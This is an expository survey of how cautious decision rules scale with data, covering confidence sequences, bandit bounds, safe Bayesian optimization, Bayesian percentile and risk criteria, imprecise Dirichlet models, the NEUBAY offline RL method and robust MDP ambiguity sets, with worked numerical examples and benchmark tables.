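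At a million observations, the confidence sequence is 1.6 times as wide as the fixed interval, and the split version is 2.9 times as wide. In the worked example with options A and B, one-sided confidence sequences for both options would delay the switch to A from 27 trials to 52.

Howard and colleagues recommend this formula only for its simplicity. Their best numerical version is at most twice as wide as an ordinary normal interval over five orders of magnitude of n.

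Much of the practical evidence comes from online experiments. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) developed a version for A/B tests, in which companies compare two designs and watch the results continuously. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a service that Adobe released after trying confidence sequences on thousands of real experiments. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulates surveys in which no attribute has any effect, and checks the results after every 10 respondents from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary tests produced far too many false positives, while the time-uniform tests kept the rate below 5%.

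An agent that knows when it will stop can use tighter bounds. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) constructs intervals for all sample sizes from m to Δm, for a chosen Δ. In one version, the multiplier is constant over that window. It equals the familiar 1.96 when Δ is 1 and must be larger for longer windows. The guarantee is approximate and requires a large m, but it justifies a constant multiplier chosen for a known horizon.

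### A rising multiplier and a shrinking width

Each of these bounds is a multiplier times a width. If the number of checks is unlimited, the multiplier must rise as data arrive, but slowly enough that the bound still shrinks. For rewards with a standard deviation of 0.5, the confidence sequence in the table equals 4.0 standard errors at 100 observations and 4.3 at a million, while the standard error itself falls by a factor of 100.

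The standard UCB rule for bandits adds √(2 ln t/n) to an arm's average reward, where t counts all rounds and n counts pulls of that arm. For an arm with 100 pulls, this term is 0.37 after 1,000 total rounds and grows to 0.53 after a million if the arm isn't pulled again. This growth is useful to an optimistic agent because it slowly makes a neglected arm attractive again.

If a pessimistic agent used the same multiplier, the lower bound for an option it had stopped trying would fall even though the evidence about that option hadn't changed. Basing the multiplier on the number of times that option has been tried avoids this. The agent can also keep the highest lower bound it has computed for an option, provided that the bounds hold at all times simultaneously and the option doesn't change.

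The same structure appears when there are too many options to try separately. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs, so an observation also reduces the uncertainty at neighbouring inputs. For each input x, it gives a mean μ(x) and a posterior standard deviation σ(x). Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, analyse an agent that picks the input with the highest value of

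μ(x) + √βₜ σ(x), where βₜ = 2 ln(|D|t²π²/(6δ))

and |D| is the number of possible inputs. The formula combines two corrections. A normal variable lies more than c standard deviations from its mean with a probability of at most exp(−c²/2). The agent needs this to hold for every input, which brings in |D|, and in every round, which brings in the 1/t² split.

In their simulations, |D| was 1,000 and δ was 10%. With these values, the multiplier √βₜ rises from 4.4 in the first round to 6.9 in round 1,000. They prove that total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds for common kernels (functions that specify how similar outputs should be), so average regret tends to zero even though the multiplier rises. Iwazaki (2025) has since tightened the bound in *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization*. For one widely used smooth kernel, total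 regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T ln T.

Srinivas and colleagues also found that their algorithm did better with βₜ divided by 5. This lowers the multiplier to between 2.0 and 3.1 over the 1,000 rounds, close to the constants engineers tend to use. In their experiments, a bad choice only reduced the reward.

### When a constant replaces the multiplier

Bad choices can do much more harm in safe Bayesian optimization, where an agent tunes something like a robot controller or a brain stimulator and must not try any setting whose performance falls below a safety threshold. The best-known method, SafeOpt, starts from a few settings known to be safe. It adds a new setting if the lower bound on a safe setting's performance, minus the most that performance could drop between the two settings, is still above the threshold. It then tests the setting whose performance is most uncertain among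 the safe ones that might be the best or might help it find more safe settings.

SafeOpt's safety therefore depends on its lower bounds. The guarantee in common use treats the performance function as fixed, not as a draw from the Gaussian process, and needs a multiplier of

B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

R bounds the noise. The information gain γ is the most that the observations so far could have revealed about the function, and it grows as more arrive. B is an upper bound on the function's norm, which measures how complex the function is under the chosen kernel.

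Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that every implementation they knew of replaced this formula with a heuristic, such as a constant of 2, 3 or 4. To test the consequences, they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a randomly generated function. For the theoretical multiplier, they used a tighter version of the formula, which an agent can compute from its data, and set δ to 1%.

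| Multiplier | Runs with an unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| Simple constant | 2,862 |
| Theoretical, with the true norm | 0 |
| Theoretical, with the norm set too low | 1,338 |

At δ = 1%, about 100 unsafe runs would have been acceptable. The experiment used only one function, so the 29% failure rate is not an estimate for real machines. In a separate test on 100 random functions, intervals with a multiplier of 2 failed to contain the whole function in 27% of datasets on average. The standard deviation was 39 percentage points, so the failure rate varied widely between functions. An engineer therefore can't assume that a multiplier that worked on one system will be safe on the next.

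Bayesian optimization is now an established way to tune real machines. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 studies that used it on control and robotics hardware. Using a constant multiplier gives up SafeOpt's guarantees, but Fiedler and colleagues accept that it can be a useful heuristic, since success has been reported in several applications. That is reasonable if a failed trial only wastes time. Where no failure is acceptable, engineers can't find a good constant by trial and error, because the trials would be unsafe.

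The third row of the table raises a harder problem, because the theoretical multiplier is reliable only if B is. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that engineers currently cannot derive B from the knowledge they usually have. Choosing a very large B doesn't solve this, because it may make the lower bounds so low that the agent never leaves its initial safe settings.

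Researchers have tried several ways around the problem:

- **Estimating the norm.** Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, estimate it from the data, with statistical guarantees, and tested their method on a real inverted pendulum.
- **Adjusting the multiplier to observed failures.** *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes a rule that makes the agent more conservative when violations exceed a chosen rate. This controls how often failures happen, so it suits problems where a few are tolerable.
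- **Taking safety out of the multiplier's hands.** Fiedler and colleagues propose LoSBO, which needs only a limit L on how steeply performance can change and a limit E on the noise. After observing y at one setting, it accepts any setting at distance d for which y − E − Ld is above the threshold.

If both limits are correct, LoSBO never makes an unsafe trial, whatever multiplier it uses for exploration. It relies on single observations and never averages them, so repeating a trial reduces its caution only when the noise happens to be strongly favourable. If the noise is uniform between −E and E, the gap between the best single-observation bound and the true value averages 2E/(n+1) after n repetitions, which falls faster than 1/√n. If noise near the limit is rare, the gap hardly shrinks.

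### Averages from adaptively collected data

Choosing what to sample next based on earlier results also biases the averages. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, stops if it lands heads, and otherwise tosses it once more. The observed share of heads is 0.625 on average, because sampling stops early when the first toss is heads.

Bandit agents usually keep sampling whatever looks good. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that each option's average observed reward is then too low in expectation, or at best unbiased. If an option starts out lucky, the agent keeps sampling it and its average drifts back towards the true value, but if it starts out unlucky, the agent stops sampling it and the average stays low.

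The proof by Nie and colleagues needs two conditions. First, if the agent would pick an option with a given average, it must also pick that option when its average is higher and its count is the same. Second, when the agent passes over an option, that option's past rewards must not affect which of the others it picks. They show that always picking the highest average and a version of the UCB rule both meet these conditions. The LCB rule also meets them when each option's penalty depends only on that option's own count.

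Their simplest example has two options that pay 0 or 1. The agent tries each once, then tries the one with the higher reward again, choosing option 1 in a tie. If both options pay 1 half the time, option 1's average has an expected value of

½ × 0.75 + ¼ × 0.25 + ¼ × 0 = 0.4375.

The first term covers a first reward of 1, the second covers a first reward of 0 from both options, and the last covers the case where only option 1 gave 0 and the agent dropped it. Option 2's average has the same expected value, so on average, each option looks worse than it is. The higher of the two averages has an expected value of 0.6875, which makes the apparent winner look better than it is, so the optimizer's curse is present in the same data.

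In simulations with three options, the bias in the estimate for the best option quickly disappeared under the UCB rule. For an agent that chose by averages, the bias levelled off without disappearing, because the agent sometimes abandoned the best option for good. A pessimistic agent can also abandon the best option this way.

Confidence sequences still cover the true mean despite this bias. Howard and colleagues show that a bound valid at all sample sizes simultaneously is also valid at a sample size that depends on the results. A fixed-sample bound lacks this guarantee, even for an offline agent that looks at its dataset only once, because the count n(s,a) depends on the rewards if the logging policy reacted to them during collection.

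## Bayesian caution

A Bayesian agent can follow one fixed rule and still grow less cautious, because the rule depends on the agent's beliefs, which change as data arrive.

The agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of each option. It updates the prior with each observation using Bayes' rule, which gives the posterior. Under a simple cautious rule, the agent values each option at the 5th percentile of its posterior, so it is 95% sure the true value is higher. As the posterior narrows, this percentile approaches the mean.

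### How much the prior matters

For an option that pays 1 or 0, the usual prior is a beta distribution. Beta(*a*, *b*) acts like a record of *a* earlier successes and *b* earlier failures. After *k* successes in *n* trials, the posterior is Beta(*a*+*k*, *b*+*n*−*k*), with a mean of (*a*+*k*)/(*a*+*b*+*n*).

The table compares two agents that both succeed in 90% of their trials. One has a weak prior, Beta(1, 1), which makes every success rate equally likely. The other has a strong prior, Beta(50, 50), which is centred on 0.5 and weighs as much as 100 trials.

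| Trials | Weak prior: mean | 5th percentile | Gap | Strong prior: mean | 5th percentile | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.833 | 0.636 | 0.198 | 0.536 | 0.458 | 0.078 |
| 100 | 0.892 | 0.838 | 0.054 | 0.700 | 0.646 | 0.054 |
| 1,000 | 0.899 | 0.883 | 0.016 | 0.864 | 0.846 | 0.017 |

Under the weak prior, the gap between the mean and the 5th percentile soon shrinks at a rate of roughly 1/√n, as the earlier penalties do. In the worked example, if each option's reward is either 1 or 0, this agent values A at 0.636 after 9 successes in 10 trials and B at 0.676 after 700 in 1,000, so it picks B. After 18 successes in 20 trials, A's value is 0.729 and the agent has switched to A. The agent using Hoeffding's inequality needed 27 trials of A to switch.

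The strong prior gives a smaller gap at ten trials, but the whole posterior is too low if the true rate is 0.9. Even after 1,000 trials, an agent with this prior is 95% sure that the rate is below 0.88.

A strong prior can also make the agent reckless, because a percentile rule protects it only against errors that are plausible under its prior. Suppose that the prior is Beta(90, 10) but the option succeeds only half the time. If half of the trials succeed, the 5th percentile is 0.81 after 10 trials, 0.65 after 100 and 0.51 after 1,000, all above the true rate of 0.5.

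### When the prior stops mattering

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives conditions under which the prior's influence disappears as data accumulate. The posterior becomes approximately normal, centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, with a standard deviation equal to that estimate's standard error. Its 5th percentile then lies 1.645 standard errors below the estimate, and at any given large sample size this percentile exceeds the true value about 5% of the time.

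The standard version of the theorem makes these assumptions:

- The observations are independent and come from one of the distributions that the model allows.
- The model has a fixed, finite number of parameters, and the data can tell the true values apart from all others.
- The probability of the data varies smoothly with the parameters, and the data carry information about each of them.
- The true values lie inside the permitted range, not at its edge.
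- The prior has a positive, continuous density around the true values.

Beta(50, 50) meets the last condition, so its influence fades, but slowly. If the true rate is 0.9, this prior lowers the posterior mean by about 40/(n+100), which exceeds the standard error until about 17,600 trials.

The condition that the true value not lie at the edge of its range often fails in an MDP, because many transitions have a probability of exactly zero. The simplest case is an option that always succeeds. With the weak prior, the 5th percentile of its success probability after n successes is 0.05^(1/(n+1)), which is 0.971 after 100. This percentile never exceeds the true value of 1, and the gap shrinks as about 3/n, faster than 1/√n. Failure of the first condition is more dangerous, because if all the models are wrong, the posterior can still narrow around a wrong answer.

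The theorem also applies to only one sample size at a time. For a fixed true rate, the percentile rule amounts to a constant multiplier of about 1.645, and like any such multiplier it eventually fails if it is checked indefinitely as data accumulate.

### Percentiles of a whole policy

In an MDP, the agent is unsure about many transition probabilities at once, and a policy's return depends on all of them. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, apply the percentile to the return as a whole. Their criterion looks for a policy π and a number y that make y as large as possible, subject to

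P(return of π ≥ y) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability comes from the posterior. Setting δ to 0.5 maximizes the median return, and setting it to 0 maximizes the worst case. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, describe 0.05 as a typical choice. They also point out a practical use for y. It is a lower bound on the return that people can check before deployment, and if it is too low, they can collect more data or try another method.

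Taking a low percentile of the total return is much less pessimistic than adding up the low percentiles of its parts. Suppose a return is the sum of 100 amounts with independent normal posteriors, each with a standard deviation of 1. The sum has a standard deviation of 10, so its 5th percentile is 16 below its mean. Adding up the 100 separate 5th percentiles gives a figure 164 below the mean, because this amounts to assuming that every estimate is too high at the same time.

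Delage and Mannor showed that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Behzadian and colleagues therefore approximate it with a robust MDP, in which the agent plans for the worst model in a set that holds at least 1−δ of the posterior probability. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter designed an agent that also plans for the worst of its most credible models, but asks a human mentor for help when its prospects under that model look bad.

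### Adjusting for risk at every step

Lin, Ren and Zhou (2021), in *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, build the caution into each backup instead. They use the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst cases. At a level of α = 0.95, it averages the worst 5% of the posterior, so it is lower than the 5th percentile. Written for rewards, their value function is

V(s, μ) = max over a of CVaR( E[ r + V(s′, μ′) ] ),

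where μ is the current posterior and μ′ is the posterior after the next observation. The inner average E covers the randomness of the next step under one model, and the CVaR covers the agent's uncertainty about which model is right. This adjustment fades as the posterior narrows.

Because the posterior is part of the state, the plan accounts for what the agent will learn along the way. The plan is also time-consistent, meaning that if it is optimal at the start, it remains optimal at every later step. A plan made by applying the CVaR once to the total cost can lack this property. Lin and colleagues show that applying the CVaR at each step is at least as pessimistic as applying it once.

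In the model used in *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024), the unknown is the distribution of an outside quantity, such as customer demand, which the agent observes whatever it does. The paper uses the Bernstein–von Mises theorem to argue that the posterior in such a process eventually concentrates on the true parameter. This is not guaranteed for a bandit agent, because its posterior for an option stops narrowing when it stops trying that option.

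Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how fast the adjustment fades for a given policy. They assume known rewards, independent observations of next states, and a share of the data for each of the policy's actions that doesn't shrink to zero. For large datasets, the CVaR lowers the backup in state s by an average of

γ × c × σ(s)/√n(s).

Here σ(s) is the standard deviation of the next state's value, n(s) is the number of observations of the policy's action in s, and c depends only on α, which the agent never changes. The value of c is 0.80 for α = 0.5 and 2.06 for α = 0.95. With γ = 0.99 and σ(s) = 10, the reduction at α = 0.95 is 2.0 after 100 observations and 0.2 after 10,000.

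These reductions lower the policy's estimated value by their discounted sum over the states it visits. The random errors in the backups also fall as 1/√n but, unlike the reductions, partly cancel when added. If only one state is uncertain, the total reduction at α = 0.95 is 2.06 standard errors, and the resulting value is too high about 2% of the time. If 100 states contribute equally and their errors are independent, the total reduction is 20.6 standard errors. So this form of caution falls at the right rate, but in long problems it can stay about ten times larger than necessary, however much data the agent collects.

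Wang and Zhou also offer a way to keep a pessimistic agent from neglecting an option forever. Their agent estimates the CVaR from 1/(1−α) random draws from the posterior, rounded up. At α = 0.95 it takes 20 draws and uses the lowest. In the worked example, suppose the agent knows that B's value is 0.7 and, starting from a uniform prior, has seen A succeed 9 times in 10. If it used the exact CVaR, it would choose B forever. A single draw for A exceeds 0.7 with a probability of 0.887, so all 20 do with a probability of 0.887²⁰, and the agent tries A in about 9% of rounds. At α = 0 it takes one draw, which is standard Thompson sampling. Wang and Zhou prove that the average regret per round tends to zero for bandits in which rewards are linear in known features.

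### Sets of priors

An agent with no good reason to choose one prior can use many. In 1996, the statistician Peter Walley proposed the imprecise Dirichlet model, which is named after the extension of the beta distribution to more than two outcomes. It includes every Dirichlet prior that has a total weight of s imaginary observations, however the prior divides them among the outcomes. If an outcome has occurred k times in N observations, the probability that it occurs next lies between

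k/(N+s) and (k+s)/(N+s).

The interval is s/(N+s) wide. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, presents Walley's example of a bag of marbles of unknown colours. The first six draws are blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. If s is 2, the probability of red could be anything from 0 to 1 before any draws, and lies between 1/8 and 3/8 after these six.

This width falls as 1/N, faster than the standard error of an observed frequency. The next table uses s = 2 and an outcome with a true probability of 0.5. The last column shows how often the lower end of the interval is above 0.5.

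| Observations | Width of interval | Standard error | Lower end too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.167 | 0.158 | 17% |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.050 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.016 | 46% |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.005 | 49% |

With 12 or more observations, the interval is narrower than one standard error, so its lower end fails as a safe estimate in the same way as the 10/n penalty.

The width of the range of estimates measures how much the answer still depends on the choice of prior, not how far the answer may be from the truth. Two people with different priors in the set will almost agree after 1,000 observations, but they can both be wrong by a standard error or more if the sample they both saw is unrepresentative.

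*Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Hutter, 2009) treats two kinds of interval separately. One covers the spread of estimates across the priors, and the other also covers the uncertainty within each posterior. In *Robust Estimators under the Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, Hutter reports that Walley suggested separate rules for decisions and inferences. For decisions, an agent would use the lowest expected value that any prior in the set gives. For inferences, it would accept a claim only if the claim is sufficiently probable under every prior.

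The two rules differ in how cautious they are. After 9 successes in 10 trials, with s = 2, the lowest expected success rate is 9/12, or 0.75, while the lowest 5th percentile is 0.53, which comes from the prior that adds two failures. After 900 successes in 1,000 trials, the two values rise to 0.898 and 0.882. In the worked example, an agent using the lowest expected value would already choose A over B after ten trials. Only the percentile includes a margin for sampling error, and that margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

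The value of s sets how fast the interval narrows. *Direct Nonparametric Predictive Inference Classification Trees* (2021) reports that Walley suggested 1 or 2. *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test* (2014) describes one way to choose s by deciding how much of the initial imprecision should remain after a single observation. In the basic model, keeping half of it gives s = 1.

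These values can be far too small for rare events. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) deals with accidents in which several components fail together. An expert may have a reasonable estimate of how often a type of failure occurs even when the records contain no cases. With s = 2, ten records without a case would cut that estimate to a sixth. The paper concludes that the model's estimates fall too fast when no cases are recorded, and it recommends using a range of values for s.

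### The case against a penalty

A Bayesian agent doesn't have to be pessimistic. It can average over its posterior and choose the policy with the highest expected return:

maximize the average of J(π, m) over the posterior,

where J(π, m) is the return of policy π in model m. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, argue for this objective in offline learning. Their method is called NEUBAY, for "neutral Bayesian", and they first released it in December 2025.

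The first example is a bandit with two arms. One arm gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the dataset contains no pulls of the other. The agent then plays 100 rounds. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, it always pulls the familiar arm, whereas without a penalty it tries the unknown arm for a few rounds and then keeps whichever looks better. Trying the unknown arm loses a little reward if that arm is worse and gains a lot if it is much better.

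Under a uniform prior, the unknown arm has an expected payout of 0.5, the same as the familiar one, so an agent with a single round has no reason to prefer it. But the better of the two arms has an average payout of 0.625. Over 100 rounds, an agent could therefore gain up to 12.5 by finding out which arm is better, minus any reward lost during the trials. This benefit depends on the agent having time to learn after deployment, and on a bad trial doing no more harm than a lost reward.

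In larger problems, an agent without a penalty needs another way to limit the effect of overestimated values. NEUBAY learns models of the environment and trains its policy on rollouts, which are imagined sequences of steps in a model. When a rollout stops after H steps, the agent's value estimate replaces all later rewards. That estimate tends to be too high, but it is weighted by γ^H, which shrinks as rollouts get longer. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the weight is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512.

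Earlier methods kept rollouts short, often 1 to 20 steps, because a model's errors accumulate. NEUBAY's rollouts often run for 64 to 512 steps. It trains 100 models as an approximate posterior and ends a rollout when they disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. It therefore uses uncertainty to limit how far it relies on its models, but subtracts nothing from the rewards. The disagreement threshold has to be high. When Ni and colleagues set it at the 90th percentile instead of the maximum, the average score on one group of tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5, because short rollouts led to severe overestimation.

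### What the theorem and the benchmarks show

Ni and colleagues support the approach with a theorem comparing the best Bayesian policy with the best worst-case policy. It assumes that γ is above 0.5. They construct a case in which, with a probability of at least δ₀, the Bayesian policy's true return is higher by more than

8r/(1−γ)² × √(ln(M/δ₀)/N) × (√C_robust − √C_Bayes).

Here r is the largest possible reward, M is the number of candidate models and N is the size of the dataset. Each C compares a model's error in the places a policy visits with its error in the places the data cover. C_robust takes the worst model for the worst-case policy. C_Bayes averages over the posterior and takes the larger of the values for the truly best policy and the Bayesian policy. For any given policy, averaging never gives a larger coefficient than taking the worst model, and it can keep the coefficient finite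 when the worst case is infinite.

The theorem shows only that such cases exist. In the proof, one arm of a bandit gives a reward half the time, and the other does so slightly more often in the true model and slightly less often in the alternative. The worst-case agent picks the first arm and gets slightly less reward on average than it could have, though that arm would have been the better choice if the alternative had been true.

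The benchmark results are mixed. The tests cover 33 datasets of simulated robot control, and the scores are averages on a normalized scale. For the last two groups, the comparison is with the best method that also learns a model.

| Group of tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (robotic hand) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
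| AntMaze (navigation) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY set the highest average score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and 3 of these gains were statistically significant. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of the 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage.

On one of these narrow datasets, in which a one-legged robot learns to hop, NEUBAY scored 54.2 and the best conservative method scored 110.8. Adding an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY raised its score to 105.8. But no single penalty worked everywhere. On D4RL locomotion, small penalties barely changed the average score, and the largest lowered it from 80.1 to 57.4. On the four AntMaze datasets where NEUBAY scored above zero, even the smallest penalty cut the average from 43.2 to 5.0.

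To test whether the gains come from adapting after deployment, Ni and colleagues also trained a version that sees only the current state and can't remember what it has tried. Memory helped on three of the four groups, but on NeoRL the version without it scored slightly higher, 66.8 against 64.7. All of the scores benefit from some access to the real task, because the researchers chose two settings per dataset by how well the final policy performed on the real task. This is common practice, but it wouldn't be possible with only stored data.

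### Learning policies that can still improve

*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a position paper by Ni, Jain and colleagues (September 2026), argues that offline training should prepare a policy for any learning it will do after deployment. Such a policy needs memory, a tendency to explore, and the ability to correct itself when an action turns out badly. A strongly pessimistic policy explores too little because it gives almost no probability to actions missing from the data. The paper cites evidence from language models that later reinforcement learning often strengthens behaviours the model already has and doesn't reliably find new ones.

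One of the three replies the paper considers is that pessimism should stay the first principle, because value estimates for unfamiliar actions are unreliable and some applications can't tolerate failures. The paper answers that long rollouts can also control overestimation, and that an agent can be moderately pessimistic and still adapt. NEUBAY's results support the claim about long rollouts only in some settings, and its developers suggest bringing penalties back where safety is critical.

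Another reply is that offline training only needs to provide a stable starting point, because online learning can improve the agent from there. The position paper accepts this when live interaction is plentiful. But when interaction is scarce or expensive, an agent that starts with a narrow range of behaviour may not get enough trials to widen that range.

According to the paper, offline methods whose policies take past observations into account or plan ahead during deployment mostly recombine behaviour from the dataset and aren't designed to test anything new. This is its response to the possible objection that many offline methods already adapt.

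There is still little direct evidence for the proposal. The paper acknowledges that benchmarks rarely measure whether a policy improves after deployment, and that most tests of adaptability have used bandits or simple changes to existing tasks. It proposes scoring agents on their total return over several episodes. The number of episodes would affect the ranking, since a pessimistic agent can score higher over one episode but lower over fifty than an agent that explores during the first few.

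## Robust Markov decision processes: how large the set of possible dynamics should be

In a robust MDP, the agent plans for the worst model in a set, called the ambiguity set. This set usually contains, for each state and action, all the transition probabilities consistent with the agent's data. A larger radius for this set makes the agent more pessimistic, as a larger penalty would, so the radius also needs a schedule for shrinking as the agent gains experience.

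An ordinary backup averages V over the next states using one estimated distribution. The robust Bellman equation uses the lowest average that any distribution in the set P(s,a) gives:

V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s,a) of ( r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′)V(s′) ).

The agent repeats this backup until the values settle, as in ordinary value iteration. Petrik and Russell (2019) prove in *Beyond Confidence Regions* that the result is a safe estimate if, in every state, the robust backup for the policy's action is no higher than the true backup. The policy's true return is then at least as high as its robust value.

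### The standard radius

The usual ambiguity set contains every distribution within an L1 distance ψ of the observed frequencies. The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences in probability over all next states, and it can be at most 2. For S states, A actions and an overall error probability of δ, Petrik and Russell give the standard radius as

ψ(s,a) = √( (2/n(s,a)) × ln(SA2^S/δ) ).

The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The L1 distance is twice the largest error in the probability of any group of next states. For one group, the chance that the observed frequency is too high by ψ/2 or more is at most exp(−nψ²/2). There are 2^S possible groups and SA state-action pairs, so the agent divides δ by SA2^S to make all the bounds hold at once.

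The agent can easily find the worst distribution in the set by moving a total probability of ψ/2 from the next states with the highest values to the one with the lowest.

In a problem with five states, two actions and δ = 5%, ψ is √(17.5/n). If the five next states have values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and each has followed the action equally often, the estimated average is 3.

| Observations | Radius | Probability moved | Worst-case average |
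|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 0.66 | 1.14 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 2.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 2.74 |

At 1,000 observations, all of the moved probability goes from the best state to the worst, so the average value drops by ψ/2 times 4, the gap between the two states' values. This drop equals the Hoeffding penalty for a range of 4, except that ln(SA2^S/δ) replaces ln(SA/δ). The penalty therefore shrinks as 1/√n, which is the right rate, but the larger logarithm makes it too large.

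### Why these sets are too large

The factor 2^S comes from requiring the guarantee to cover every possible value function, although the agent plans with only one. This factor makes the reduction 1.3 times as large in the five-state problem, 3.1 times as large with 100 states and two actions, and 8.1 times as large with 1,000 states. The squared radius grows roughly in proportion to S, so the number of observations the agent needs per state and action also grows with S.

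Petrik and Russell show how much of the radius comes from not knowing the value function. If the agent knew only the order of the states from best to worst, it could replace SA2^S in the formula with S²A. For 1,000 states, the radius would then be about one sixth as large.

An agent that reasons in terms of repeated sampling can't drop the factor, because it computes V from the same data as the frequencies, so errors in the two may be correlated. Petrik and Russell point out that this difficulty disappears in a Bayesian analysis, which treats the data, and therefore any V computed from them, as fixed. Only the true dynamics remain uncertain, and the bound has to hold only for that V.

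Standard sets are also "rectangular", meaning the worst case in one state doesn't limit the worst case in another. This keeps the problem easy to solve, but the separate worst cases add up, as the low percentiles did in the earlier sum of 100 amounts.

Finally, the constants are loose, because the inequalities have to hold for every distribution the data could come from. Luong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, measured the slack in a related penalty. Their agent estimates the lowest average reward that an option could have if its rewards shifted by a limited amount after data collection. It then subtracts a confidence penalty for sampling error. For a single option and 95% confidence, the theoretical penalty is

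√(π/(2n)) + √(ln(20)/(2n)).

A simulation covered 58 reward distributions at 20 sample sizes between 10 and a million, with 1,000 datasets for each combination. The error did not exceed the penalty in any of the 1.16 million datasets. At every sample size, the penalty was at least 2.79 times the 95% quantile of the actual error, even for the distribution with the largest errors. At ten observations the penalty was 0.78 and the quantile was 0.26, and at a million they were 0.0025 and 0.00085. Both fall as 1/√n, so the ratio between them doesn't shrink with more data. An agent whose penalty is 2.79 times too large needs 7.8 times as much data to bring it down to a given size.

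Luong and colleagues also used validation data to choose what share of the penalty to apply, working with recommendation logs from a fashion retailer. The best share was 25% for two sections of the shop and 10% for the third. Applying less than the full penalty gives up the guarantee, and this test is weak evidence for any particular share, because a method with no confidence penalty did almost as well in each section and clicks were so rare that the differences may be due to chance.

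### Sets built from a posterior

Petrik and Russell replace the general inequality with the agent's posterior. The simpler of their two methods uses a credible set, the smallest L1 ball around the posterior mean that holds at least 1 − δ/(SA) of the posterior probability. The agent draws 1,000 distributions from the posterior, sorts them by distance from the mean and sets the radius to the smallest distance that includes the required share of them.

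Their other method, RSVF ("robustification with sensible value functions"), doesn't require the set to contain the true distribution. For a given value function V, the agent finds the number g that the true average of V exceeds with posterior probability 1 − δ/(SA). A set is safe if the lowest average of V under any of its distributions is g or less. Even a set containing one distribution is enough if V averages g under it, though that distribution is almost certainly not the true one.

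In the five-state example, with a uniform prior and 100 observations, g is about 0.35 below the mean, while the standard set lowers the average by 0.83. With 1,000 observations, these reductions shrink to 0.11 and 0.26.

In a full MDP, the right sets depend on V and V depends on the sets, so RSVF alternates between them:

1. Build the smallest sets that are safe for every value function found so far.
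2. Solve the robust MDP with these sets.
3. If the sets are not safe for the new value function, add it to the list and start again.

The procedure may never stop, in which case the agent can fall back on credible sets wherever the safety condition still fails.

Petrik and Russell tested the methods by measuring how far the guaranteed return was from the best achievable return. In a problem with one transition and a target error rate of 5%, RSVF's guarantee was too high in 5% of the datasets, matching the target. The standard sets and the credible sets never gave a guarantee that was too high, so both were wider than they needed to be. In RiverSwim, a standard small test problem, the credible sets were only slightly better than the standard ones because the prior held little information. RSVF improved on both by a clear margin.

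*Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel and Petrik, 2018), an earlier workshop paper by the same researchers, reports that RSVF's bounds were tighter than those from credible sets by almost a factor of 2 in a model of managing an invasive species. This result improves the guarantee but doesn't show that the resulting policies earned more reward.

RSVF was still too cautious in the full MDPs, where its guarantees never failed. Russel and Petrik attribute this to splitting δ across states, building each set approximately, and assuming rectangularity. The size of the gain also depends heavily on the prior, and one can construct examples where it is arbitrarily large or small.

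### A schedule with a chosen exponent

Some methods set the radius by a simple formula instead of deriving it from a confidence level. Smirnova, Dohmatob and Mary (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use a radius of

ε(s) = C n(s)^(−η),

where n(s) counts visits to state s, and C and η are positive constants that the designer chooses. They bound the agent's loss after N rounds by a multiple of C(S/N)^η, so the loss falls as N^(−η). They suggest η = 1/2, because averages have errors of order 1/√N.

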